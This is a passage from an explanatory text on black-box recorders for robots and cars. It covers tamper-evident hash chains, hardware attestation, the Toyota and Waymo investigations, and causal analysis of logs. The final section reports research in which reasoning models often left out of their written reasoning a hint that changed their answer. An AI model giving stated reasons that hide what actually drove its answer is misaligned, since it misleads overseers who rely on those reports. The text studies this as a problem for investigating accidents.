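Four cameras, each recording compressed video at 5 megabits per second, together add 2.5 MB per second. This brings the total to about 10.7 GB an hour, or 60 MB for a 20-second window.

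That is not much for an ordinary disk, since one terabyte would hold about 93 hours, or more than 11 eight-hour days. Moving the data is harder. Uploading it live would take a steady connection of about 24 megabits per second for each robot, and a fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would generate 86 terabytes daily. A memory unit tough enough to survive a fire or a crash also costs more than an ordinary disk. A common solution is therefore to overwrite old data continuously and save a short window when an event such as a sudden jolt triggers the recorder.

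The trigger can miss the event. A delivery robot that nudges someone at 0.8 m/s may be jolted no more than when it hits a kerb. A 20-second window may also end too soon. The dispute over when the Tallinn robot left the scene, for example, concerns events minutes after the collision. *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for managing robot training data, handles a smaller version of this problem. An object may slide or a drawer rebound after the robot's last command, so the system waits for things to settle and then records a final observation.

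Keeping a second, sparse log for far longer preserves much of what a recording window loses. Storing the robot's time, position, speed, control mode and software version in 64 bytes every second takes only about 2 GB a year. Such a log would establish where the Tallinn robot was and when a person took over, but not what colour its software classified the light as.

Video compression also discards information. Uncompressed video from a high-definition colour camera at 30 frames a second takes up about 187 MB per second, some 300 times more than the compressed stream. If the robot's network processed the original images, an investigator who reruns it on the compressed images may get a different result. Calvert (2026), in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, therefore prefers lossless logs for a research humanoid, covering the sensors,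 the state of the behaviour software, the controller's variables and the configuration.

### What to keep from a learned model

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argued that an ethical black box could reveal exactly why a robot made a wrong decision by recording the internal states of its "ethical governor", a component that reasons about right and wrong. That is plausible for a program with explicit rules, because each state has a meaning. In a neural network, the intermediate states are mostly numbers with no agreed meaning, and there are many of them. For example, a network with 32 layers that computes 4,096 numbers per layer for each of 300 pieces of input would produce about 79 MB per decision, at 2 bytes per number. At five decisions a second, that is more than 100 times as much data as all the robot's joints and cameras produce.

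*Auditable Agents* (2026), a paper about software agents, argues for recording the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them, instead of every internal state. A log entry showing that an agent queried a database is of little use without the query and the answer. Likewise, in a robot with separate reasoning and movement models, such as Gemini Robotics 2, an entry showing that the reasoning model called the movement model is of little use without the instruction it sent.

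Recording each component's complete input and output takes much less storage than recording what happens inside it. If a movement network receives one colour image of 224 × 224 pixels five times a second, storing those images uncompressed takes 0.75 MB per second. That is less than a third of the compressed video from the four cameras, and it preserves exactly what the network received. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for replaying the runs of software agents, also stores the model version and the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its output. The replay is faithful only if the output depends on nothing else, such as a clock or a database that can give a different reading the next time.

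The recorder needs to identify the model version, because a robot may call a model that runs on another company's servers and changes without notice. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore records both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reports. For a model stored on the robot, the log can hold a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. *Labference* (2026), a test system for laboratory robots, stores hashes, random seeds, settings, the target the robot committed to and the target it measured.

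Many models also write explanations or progress notes, which are worth storing, but the record of what the robot did should not depend on them. In *LogLook* (2026), a study of a robot planner, the surrounding software rather than the model writes a line for each command. The line gives the gripper's measured opening and height afterwards, or "NOT EXECUTED" if the motion software rejected the command. A robot with a safety filter likewise needs to record both the movement the network proposed and the movement the filter allowed. Without both, an investigator could mistake a network that kept proposing dangerous movements for a careful one.

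### Recording homes and bystanders

A recorder that is more useful to investigators also intrudes more on people's privacy. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) expected the care robot's recorder to store video, voice recordings, data from sensors around the home, and the robot's estimate of its user's condition. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends that standards should require black boxes for robots, but acknowledges that the boxes would give data thieves another target.

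China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots on 2 December 2026. The standard would require informed consent, automatic safeguards in private settings, encrypted storage of biometric data, deletion within set time limits, and irreversible erasure when a robot is scrapped, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). An owner can give consent at home, but a delivery robot cannot get it from everyone it passes on the pavement.

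Deletion protects those people, but it can also destroy evidence. Trudy Perez fell in the autumn of 2023, and her lawsuit was still in the news in 2026. A rule that erased everything after 30 days would have deleted the robot's records unless someone had saved them after the accident. Keeping only a short window of data when a trigger fires handles this conflict fairly well, provided the trigger works. The robot overwrites nearly all of its recording of an eight-hour day and keeps 20 seconds, less than a thousandth, for as long as a claim might last. Limiting access also helps, and IEEE 1616.1 includes a lock on the car recorder's connector.

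Makers could go further and store only numbers, such as each person's distance and speed, instead of images. That would be enough to check whether the delivery robot braked for a pedestrian it had detected. But if its software missed her, the numbers would not include her, and an investigator would need the images or the raw laser data to discover that she was there.

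## How can a log be trusted?

Suppose the delivery robot hits a pedestrian, and an entry in its log shows that it detected her at 1.0 m and braked at once. Her lawyer could raise four doubts about this evidence, and a remedy for one does little for the others. Someone may have altered the log after the accident. The recorder may have left out other entries that would change how this one is interpreted. A sensor or the recorder may have been wrong, so that the entry is authentic but false. Or the entry may be accurate, but the robot may not have been running the software that its maker had verified.

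### Chaining the entries

The checksum in the draft ethical black box standard does not stop a forger, who can change an entry and recalculate its checksum. A hash chain makes this harder, because each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash.

A toy version can be checked by hand. The delivery robot logs the distance to the nearest person once a second, in centimetres. A woman crosses in front of it, and the entries are 180, 95 and 160. The recorder starts with an arbitrary fingerprint, 412. For each entry, it makes a new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 37, adding the distance and keeping the last three digits. The first sum is 412 × 37 + 180 = 15,424, which leaves 424. The second is 424 × 37 + 95 = 15,783, which leaves 783, and the third is 783 × 37 + 160 = 29,131, which leaves 131.

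The robot should have braked at 95 cm but did not. So someone at the company changes 95 to 105 in the log, which puts the woman outside the 1.0 m limit.

| Entry | Original distance (cm) | Stored fingerprint | Distance after the change (cm) | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 424 | 180 | 424 |
| 2 | 95 | 783 | 105 | 793 |
| 3 | 160 | 131 | 160 | 501 |

An investigator who repeats the arithmetic gets 793 for the second entry, but the log has 783. If the forger replaces 783 with 793, the third entry fails instead, because the sum now gives 501 and the log has 131. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every fingerprint from the second entry to the end of the log.

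Three digits are too few in practice, since a forger could easily find another distance with the same fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces fingerprints of up to 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

The chain protects whatever the recorder wrote, whether or not it is true. If a faulty scanner reports 280 cm for the first entry, the chain starts from 280 and every fingerprint matches. If the recorder never logs the 95 cm reading, the entries 180 and 160 produce the fingerprints 424 and 848, which is also a valid chain. Deleting the newest entries also leaves a valid, shorter chain. Numbered entries at fixed intervals, like the heartbeat that the exoskeleton investigators asked for, make some gaps visible. But a forger with the whole log and enough time can renumber the entries and recalculate every fingerprint, leaving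 no trace in the log that its last fingerprint used to be 131.

### Keeping a fingerprint out of the maker's reach

The remedy is to anchor the chain, which means sending the latest fingerprint to someone outside the company. If an insurer received the fingerprint 131 on the day of the accident, a log that ends in 501 is not the original. The insurer holds only the fingerprint, so it learns nothing about the people on the pavement.

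In *Black Block Recorder*, White, Caiazza and colleagues (2019) published a design of this kind for robots. They were concerned that a robot's maker might cut short or alter its records after an accident, and that strangers can get at a robot working in public. In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) describes carrying out attacks on robots' software and hardware, so tampering by outsiders is a realistic worry.

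In White's design, a recorder program runs in a protected part of the robot's computer and takes messages directly from sources such as the laser scanner and the planner. It writes the log to ordinary storage and sends numbered fingerprints of it, called checkpoints, to a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that several organisations hold in copies and extend by agreement, so that none of them can rewrite it alone. The series of fingerprints starts from a random number, so that two logs with similar openings don't produce the same series. After a power failure, the recorder resumes from the last fingerprint. *Hyperledger Fabric Blockchain and ROS 2 Integration for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2022) describes the design as an early use of blockchains for tamper-evident logging and connects a blockchain to ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots.

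A blockchain is useful when the maker, the owner and the regulator do not trust any single record keeper. If they all trust the insurer, a daily email to the insurer would do much the same job.

Entries made since the last checkpoint are unprotected. If a robot sends a checkpoint every minute, up to a minute of entries can be rewritten, and after a crash those are the entries people argue about. White and colleagues' design lets the recorder publish a checkpoint at any time, so a maker could have a sudden jolt trigger one if the robot has a network connection. Anchoring doesn't ensure that entries are true, but it forces anyone who wants to falsify the log to do so before they know whether there will be an accident.

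### Which software was running

A robot can write its software version into its own log, but a modified program can write the old version number. Attestation provides evidence from the hardware instead, usually from a small security chip called a trusted platform module.

The process begins with a measured start-up. Each piece of software computes the hash of the next piece before starting it, and the chip adds that hash to a register as a hash chain adds an entry. In the delivery robot, the order might be the start-up program, the operating system, the planner and the neural network's parameters. A change to any of them, or to their order, produces a different final value. An outside party requests this value by sending a fresh random number, and the chip signs the value and the number together with a key it holds. The outsider compares the value with the one the verified software produces.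 Because the signed reply must contain the new number, the robot cannot reuse a reply from before someone changed its software.

This evidence covers the software but not the log. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes linking the two by including a hash of the AI agent's recorded action in the data that the chip signs. Sokolov compares the agent's own record to an aircraft crew's logbook. The record can be honest and tamper-evident, but it comes from software that the operator controls, so an operator who swapped the model or switched off a safety filter could still produce a correctly signed record. Sokolov compares the hardware evidence to a flight data recorder, which is more trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. The agent's record supplies information that the chip cannot, such as who authorised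 the action.

Sokolov tried this on a software imitation of the chip. The checking program accepted a correct, fresh reply, flagged a swapped model as a mismatch and identified a reused reply as out of date. It also rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine signature. The test used a placeholder fingerprint instead of a real model, so it shows that the procedure works but not that a real robot would resist an attacker. Anyone who relies on the procedure also has to trust the chip's vendor and whoever does the checking.

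Attestation could have supplied the missing evidence that the inspection robot with the model-checked supervisor was running the verified program. It could not do so for a robot that calls a model on another company's server, because the robot's chip cannot measure that model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists this as an open problem.

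A measured start-up also records only what the computer loaded, so the chip's register stays the same if an error corrupts the program's memory an hour later.

### When the recorder shares the fault

The robot black box in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) is a separate device with its own power supply, so it can keep recording when the robot's power fails. It records the robot's data traffic, so if the perception software misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian won't appear in the log either. The log's agreement with the software is therefore no evidence that the software was right. To catch such an error, the recorder needs its own input.

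Koopman explained the same principle to an Oklahoma jury in 2013, when he testified about the computer that controlled a Toyota's engine (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). He argued that a safe design needs two computers with separate inputs that check each other. If one reads the accelerator pedal at 15 degrees and the other at 16, they keep running, but if the other reads 30, both shut down. In Toyota's design, two chips shared one converter that turned voltages into numbers. Koopman also objected that the checks ran on the same processors as the calculations they were checking.

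### The Toyota dispute

Many drivers had complained that their Toyotas accelerated on their own. The company recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal could stick, but some people suspected the electronics. In 2010, NHTSA asked NASA to examine the electronic throttle, while its own staff inspected 58 crashed cars and read their event data recorders.

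NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) reports that six of the 58 recorders had no usable data. Five were empty, probably because the impact was too weak to trigger them, and one held data from a different, smaller impact. According to Toyota's notes on its recorders, which NHTSA published, a power failure can also interrupt the recording, and a later event may overwrite an earlier one if no airbag deployed.

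Another 12 cases turned out not to involve unintended acceleration. In one of the remaining 40, a floor mat had trapped the accelerator, and the recorder showed a high, steady pedal reading with the brake lights on throughout. NHTSA concluded that the driver had most likely pressed the wrong pedal in the other 39. In 29 of those 39, the recorder showed no braking.

Some people disputed the recorders' accuracy, partly because the device for reading them was a prototype. NHTSA compared the data with the physical evidence from each crash and drove test cars with independent instruments that measured speed, pedal position and brake-light status. These tests are good evidence that the recorder is accurate in a car that is working properly, but weaker evidence about a car whose engine computer has failed and might be sending the recorder false pedal readings.

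The brake data partly answers that objection. NHTSA's *Supplemental Report, DP14-003, EDR Examples* explains that, in the Corolla, the brake signal reaches the recorder by a different path from the speed, engine and accelerator signals. If the inspected cars were built the same way, a fault on the path shared by the other three signals would not explain why 29 recorders showed no braking. The floor-mat case also shows that the recorder could reveal a trapped pedal.

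The software that translates the recorder's memory can introduce errors. For one of the 39 cars, a Camry that drove into a hair salon, the first version of Toyota's software showed the accelerator as "OFF" in five of the six entries, so the engine appeared to speed up before anyone touched the pedal. An updated version showed voltages instead, according to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (August 2015), and several of the "OFF" entries turned out to be light presses. According to an analysis of another Toyota's recorder on the website of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, only the raw memory contents guarantee a correct translation.

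### The car without a recorder

The case that brought Koopman to court concerned a 2005 Camry. In 2007 its driver, Jean Bookout, 76, left an Oklahoma freeway and crashed at the bottom of the exit ramp, and her passenger died. Toyota's lawyer told the jury that Bookout had made a mistake (Claims Journal, 2013), but the car had no black box that recorded the driver's actions (Middleboro Review, *Embedded Expert*, 2013). The trial therefore could not test Toyota's crash recorders, and the argument about records concerned the fault codes that the engine computer stores when it detects a problem.

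Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, spent about 18 months examining Toyota's source code with a team. In his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, he argued that a single memory error could stop one part of the engine software, which he called Task X, and leave the throttle open. The same task ran the five fail-safe modes and was needed for most of the fault codes. If it stopped, the computer might store no code, and restarting the car would clear the problem.

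This weakens part of NHTSA's reasoning. The agency and NASA had considered whether two faults in the pedal sensor could combine to open the throttle. They expected that less dangerous versions of the same faults would then have left many codes and warranty claims, and they found no sign of them. The argument is strong for sensor faults, because a working computer would detect most of them, but weak for a fault that disables the program responsible for reporting faults.

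According to the slides, NASA had also received wrong information. It understood that the main processor's memory could correct errors, which Barr disputed, and that a critical memory area was 41 per cent full, while Barr calculated 94 per cent. According to NHTSA's report, NASA found no software flaw that would cause unintended acceleration. In the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr counters that NASA failed to find such a defect but never ruled one out.

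Barr could not identify the defect in Bookout's car with certainty, and relied on physical evidence and testimony that she had been braking. The jury sided with the plaintiffs and Toyota settled. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Graham Esdale, told Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a safety consultancy, that two skid marks on the ramp helped decide the case. The marks are evidence of braking, but they don't establish that the throttle was open. To show that it was, the plaintiffs argued that the car should have stopped in a shorter distance.

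A critique in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) calls Barr's theory "not credible". If Task X died and the driver then pressed or released the brake, a second chip monitoring the main processor would force the throttle to idle after about 0.2 seconds, and the brakes could then stop the car. Barr's slides describe an exception, in which the driver is already touching the brake when the task dies. In vehicle tests of that situation, the chip did not act until the driver's foot came fully off the pedal, and the car ran on for more than 30 seconds. So the theory holds only if Bookout was already touching the brake when the task died and never fully lifted her foot. The critic had not seen the source code, and several carmakers later hired the critic's company. A recorder with its own sensors on the brake and the throttle could have settled the question.

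### Testing a log against outside evidence

Camera footage and physics can show that a log is wrong even if it is complete and unaltered. Suppose a shop's camera films the delivery robot at 25 frames a second, and the robot takes 40 frames, or 1.6 seconds, to cover 2.0 m between two marks on the pavement, so its speed was 1.25 m/s. If the log gives 0.8 m/s, the wheel sensor may be misreading or someone may have changed the entry. The damage can also be checked against the log, because a robot at 1.25 m/s carries about 2.4 times as much energy into a collision as one at 0.8 m/s.

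One of NHTSA's published examples contains physically implausible speeds. The recorder in a 2010 Corolla that hit a building gave its speed as 24.9 mph one second before the crash and 47.2 mph when the recording was triggered. NHTSA treats these figures as the car's real speed, but that jump would require an acceleration of about 10 m/s². Even if the first reading was half a second old, the car would have needed more than 6 m/s², too much for an ordinary front-wheel-drive car. The recorder takes its speed from the front wheels, so a likely explanation is that they were spinning. The log may still be right that the accelerator was fully down, but not about how fast the car hit the building.

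In another case, outside evidence supported the log. A complaint said a Corolla was stopped with the brake on when it accelerated into a tree. Its recorder showed 44.7 mph five seconds before the trigger, on a road with a 35 mph limit, and braking only in the last second or so. NHTSA obtained the police report, weather records and an aerial photograph, which pointed to a sharp, unlit bend on a wet night. These sources did not depend on the car's electronics, so their agreement with the recorder is much stronger evidence than agreement between two of the car's own computers.

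### Clocks

A dispute may depend on which of two events happened first, and a log can be misleading about their order even when the recorder uses a single clock. In June 2014 a 2010 Corolla hit a parked car. In the last 1.8 seconds of the record, its speed rose from 3.7 to 7.5 mph and its engine speed doubled. In the final entry the brake was on and the accelerator was at idle. Safety Research & Strategies (2014) summarised the record as showing the brake on, the accelerator pedal off and the speed doubling.

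The values in one row came from different moments, according to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (May 2015). The brake value was current, but the accelerator value updated only every 0.524 seconds, and the recorder saved one row a second. If the accelerator value updated 0.85 and 0.33 seconds before the impact, the driver could have pressed the pedal for half a second in between without the press being recorded. NHTSA's tests confirmed that a short, rapid press could go unrecorded and still produce the recorded speeds.

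The record is therefore compatible with a driver who hit the accelerator and reached the brake only at the moment of impact, but it doesn't prove that she did. To establish that, NHTSA relied on tests in which the brakes worked and the car did not accelerate when the driver braked with any meaningful force.

Comparing a log with another device's record can put events in the wrong order if the two clocks disagree. Suppose the delivery robot is waiting at a kerb and, according to its log, starts to move at 14:03:10.30. A shop's camera, whose clock is 0.2 seconds slow, shows a woman stepping in front of it at 14:03:10.20. She actually stepped out at 14:03:10.40, a tenth of a second after the robot started. Anyone who used the uncorrected times would wrongly conclude that the robot set off towards someone already in its way.

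Errors of this size accumulate easily. A clock that runs slow by 20 parts per million, which is normal for cheap electronics, loses 0.2 seconds in under three hours. Anchoring the log doesn't help, because a blockchain preserves the order of its entries but not their accurate times, as White and colleagues point out. It also can't help with the woman's step, which is not in the robot's log.

Investigators can correct for a difference between the two clocks if both devices recorded the same event. The robot's log has the jolt of the collision at 14:03:12.00, and the camera first shows contact at 14:03:11.80, so the robot's clock is 0.2 seconds ahead. At 25 frames a second, the camera's timing is uncertain by about 0.04 seconds, so the robot still started first. If the camera took only five frames a second, the uncertainty would be about 0.2 seconds, twice the gap between the two movements,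 and investigators could not tell from the video who moved first.

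## How does one get from a log to a cause?

Suppose the delivery robot's log is complete and accurate and shows that the robot braked late before hitting a pedestrian. An investigator still has to establish separately whether the robot broke its rule, whether the breach caused the contact, and whether it caused her injury. The investigator can answer the first question from the log, but the other two depend on what would have happened if the robot had behaved differently, which no sensor records.

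### Checking the log against the rule

In this collision, a woman is 1.0 m in front of the robot at time zero and walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot is moving towards her at 0.8 m/s, so the gap closes at 2.4 m/s. The log has ten entries a second.

| Time (s) | Distance to the woman (m) | Robot's deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0 |
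| 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.0 |

An engineer first has to choose an acceptable delay before braking, say 0.1 seconds. Signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measurements that change over time, can then express the rule as

G( near → F[0, 0.1] (b ≥ 1.0) )

Here "near" is true whenever the moving robot detects a person within 1.0 m, and b is its deceleration in m/s². G means "at every moment", and F[0, 0.1] means "at some moment between now and 0.1 seconds from now".

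A program can evaluate this formula on the log and produce a score as well as a pass or fail. The statement b ≥ 1.0 scores b − 1.0. F takes the best score in its window, and G takes the worst score over all the moments when "near" is true. At 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, neither the current entry nor the next one shows any braking, so each scores −1.0. The entry at 0.3 seconds scores 0, because full braking follows within the window. The worst score is therefore −1.0, which means the robot fell 1.0 m/s² short of the required braking. A robot that braked on time with worn brakes, at 0.9 m/s², would score −0.1. A robot that obeyed perfectly would score only 0, so the engineer would set the threshold slightly below 1.0 to allow for sensor noise.

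The score would also be −1.0 if the robot had never braked. To measure lateness, the engineer can calculate how much earlier the robot would have had to start braking to satisfy the rule, which is 0.3 seconds here. Neither figure measures harm, since a robot that brakes late and touches nobody can get the same figures.

### What the late braking changed

By 0.4 seconds the gap is down to 4 cm. The robot and the woman collide at about 0.42 seconds, when the robot has slowed only to 0.78 m/s.

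If it had braked at time zero, the gap after t seconds would have been 1.0 − 2.4t + t²/2 metres, which reaches zero at

t = 2.4 − √(2.4² − 2) ≈ 0.46 seconds

Without the breach, the robot would still have been moving at 0.34 m/s, so the breach did not cause the contact. It did raise the closing speed from 1.94 m/s to 2.38 m/s, which increased the impact energy by about 50 per cent.

That answer depends on how fast she was walking.

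| Woman's walking speed (m/s) | Braking 0.4 s late | Braking at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stops with 0.36 m to spare | Stops with 0.68 m to spare |
| 0.6 | Hits her at 0.44 m/s | Stops with 0.20 m to spare |
| 1.0 | Hits her at 0.64 m/s | Hits her at 0.11 m/s |
| 1.6 | Hits her at 0.78 m/s | Hits her at 0.34 m/s |

Below about 0.30 m/s, the robot stops in time even when it brakes late. Above about 0.85 m/s, it hits her even when it brakes at once. Between those speeds, the delay determines whether the robot hits her while moving or has already stopped.

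An investigator can calculate her speed fairly precisely from the log. Between the first and last entries, the gap closed by 0.96 m and the robot covered 0.32 m of that, so she covered 0.64 m in 0.4 seconds. If each distance reading could be off by up to 2 cm, her speed was between 1.5 and 1.7 m/s. Without those readings, the investigator would have to guess whether she was strolling or walking briskly, and the conclusion would depend on that guess.

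Prompt braking would have stopped the robot before she reached it only if the robot had also been travelling more slowly or had started to brake from further away. The distance proof for this robot holds with a 1.0 m threshold only at speeds up to about 0.39 m/s. At that speed, the robot would have been at rest when she reached it if it had braked on time, but still moving at about 0.29 m/s if it had braked 0.4 seconds late.

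Investigators can usually establish only how likely it is that the extra speed caused her injury. Injury researchers estimate the chance of a given injury at each impact speed. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo uses such estimates in its simulated tests. Waymo counts a collision with a pedestrian as a serious injury event if the predicted chance of serious injury is at least 10 per cent for an adult or 1.5 per cent for a child.

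Suppose the woman had a 20 per cent chance of a fracture in the collision that happened and a 12 per cent chance in the gentler one. If a harder impact never prevents a fracture, then of every 20 women who broke a bone in the actual collision, 12 would have broken it anyway. So there is a 40 per cent chance that the delay caused this woman's fracture. If she had to prove that the delay more likely than not caused it, she would fail, even though the robot plainly broke its rule.

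### When removing one cause changes nothing

The comparison above is the but-for test, which courts use widely. Under it, a breach caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without the breach. The test gives a strange answer when either of two causes would have been enough alone. Suppose the delivery robot is waiting at a kerb when its planner and a remote operator send "go" at the same instant, and it rolls into a woman standing in front of it. Either command alone would have started the robot, so removing just one would not have prevented the collision, and by the but-for test neither command caused it.

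The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair, which Halpern simplified in 2015. An investigator writes down the relevant facts as variables, with equations for how they depend on each other. In this case, the robot moves if either the planner's command or the operator's command is present. A set of facts is a cause of the outcome if changing them would have prevented it and changing only some of them would not. In testing this, the investigator may hold other facts as they actually were. Preventing the collision would have required removing both commands, so the pair is the cause and each command is part of it. Under a related measure by Hana Chockler and Halpern, each command has a degree of responsibility of one half.

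Holding facts fixed matters when one cause takes effect before another can. Suppose the planner's "go" arrives first, and the operator's arrives 0.2 seconds later, when the robot is already moving and ignores it. Without the planner's command, the operator's would have started the robot, so the planner's command again fails the but-for test. But the robot never carried out the operator's command. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the planner's command, the robot stays at the kerb, so the planner's command is a cause. Holding facts fixed never makes the operator's command a cause, because the planner's would have started the robot anyway.

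The legal scholar Richard Wright reached a similar conclusion in 1985, arguing that a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The planner's "go", a working motor and a woman in the way were together sufficient for the collision. Without the "go", the other two conditions would not have been sufficient, so the "go" was a cause.

Both approaches depend on which facts the investigator includes. If the log stores the two commands but not which one the robot carried out, the simultaneous case and the 0.2-second case can look the same.

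### Replaying the event

The worked collision needed only a few lines of algebra. For a real robot, investigators can use counterfactual replay, which means re-running the recorded event in simulation with one thing changed. They first reconstruct the scene from the log and run it unchanged to check that the simulated robot does what the real one did. If it doesn't, a changed run is poor evidence about the accident. They then make the change, such as removing the delay, and see whether the collision still happens.

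People are usually the hardest part to simulate. In the simplest kind of replay, they follow their recorded paths whatever the robot does. The calculation above did this, keeping the woman walking at 1.6 m/s even when the robot braked early. A real person might have stopped when she noticed the robot slowing. To avoid contact, she would have had to stop within about 0.43 seconds, which is faster than most people could manage, so the conclusion is fairly safe here. It would be much less safe if she had had three or four seconds to react.

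Some replays substitute a simulated human driver for the machine to compare the two. Waymo did this after one of its cars hit a child.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving north past an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo braked and struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

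According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo said its peer-reviewed model showed that "a fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no impact speed in its preliminary account, so the 6 mph figure still rests on Waymo's data.

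The comparison is sensitive to the assumed reaction time. If the car and the human both brake at a steady 8 m/s², a hard emergency stop, the car needs about 3.2 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human covers about 1.2 m while slowing from 17 to 14 mph. At 17 mph, that 2.0 m difference means the human starts braking about 0.26 seconds after the car. If the human reacted a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would be about 11.6 mph instead of 14, and a tenth of a second later it would be about 16 mph.

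Waymo's post does not name the model, but Koopman reads the claim as referring to something like the company's NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict") model. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, NIEON estimates when a driver would respond to a surprising event, then steadily increases braking to a maximum. It can also steer.

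The model is a demanding benchmark in some ways. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, say that no real population of drivers performs at its level, because all drivers look away from the road at times. The simulation also tests braking, swerving left and swerving right and uses the best result, whereas a person has to choose one. Waymo can make the benchmark stricter by shortening the model's response time, and does so for pedestrians.

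The main objection is about when the simulated human takes over. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* argues that the model starts when the child becomes visible, so it leaves out whether the driver should already have been going more slowly at school drop-off time. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), similarly separates avoiding a dangerous situation from responding to one, and measures only the response. In 16 reconstructed conflicts, Waymo's system removed 93 per cent of the serious injury risk and NIEON removed 84 per cent.

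Waymo's figures provide a test of Koopman's point. Braking at a fixed rate over a fixed distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 289 − 36 = 253. The square of 15 is 225, so a car that began the same braking at the same spot at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. A human driving at 10 mph, with the slower reactions assumed above, would also have stopped.

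A replay that changes the driver at the moment the girl appears favours Waymo, while one that changes the car's speed beforehand suggests that the collision was avoidable. The second replay assumes that the slower car is in the same place when she appears, but it would have arrived later, and she might already have crossed or been elsewhere in the road.

The 15 mph figure matches the limit in a school zone that, according to the NTSB, ended about 40 feet before the crash site. The crash itself happened in a 25 mph school zone, so the car was under the limit where it hit her. These figures also don't show that it was speeding earlier, since it could have left the slower zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently to 17.

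Benchmark designers face the same choice about the starting speed. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests driving models by inserting hazards into their path. It takes the car's measured speed as given, and treats a collision as unavoidable if no steady braking of up to 8 m/s² from that speed could prevent it. When the hazard was only half a second ahead, 22 per cent of cases in one dataset and 28 per cent in another counted as unavoidable.

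Regulators are examining the earlier part of the drive. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car used appropriate caution. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened it, lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA later requested the same kinds of video and planning data as in the school bus investigation, along with any simulations of the event. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the spaces for the answers are blank. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that Waymo should release the video so people could see what the child was doing before she emerged.

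The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The Straits Times mentioned the NHTSA investigation on 9 November 2026 without reporting an outcome.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are evidence

A log may also contain the robot's reasons for acting. Alt, Picklum and colleagues (2025), in *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments*, describe a system for laboratory robots that they say records why the robot took each action and what it believed at the time. For example, the log can show that the robot tried a second method of detecting an object because it had low confidence in the first.

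A log entry is good evidence of a cause when the program used the recorded value to choose its next step. In the inspection robot with the model-checked supervisor, the belief "too close" triggers the stop command. Anyone with the code can confirm that the supervisor would not have sent the command without that belief. The laboratory system also produces written explanations by comparing what happened with a simulation. The software infers these explanations after the action, so they could be wrong about its cause.

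Written reasons from a language model are harder to rely on, even when the model writes them before it acts. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and examining the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. The hint had influenced the answer in those cases, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now well over a year old and neither was controlling a robot, but the experiment shows that a fluent explanation can leave out a factor that changed the answer.

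The researchers could detect the omission because they compared what the model did with and without the hint. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) used a similar comparison to test how much the planned paths of six driving models depended on seeing a pedestrian. In situations that called for a reaction, seeing the pedestrian improved the models' safety score by 0.00 to 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. Substituting the human driver's actual path improved it by 0.57. When seeing the pedestrian changed the outcome, it turned a collision into a clean pass about as often as it turned a clean pass into a collision.

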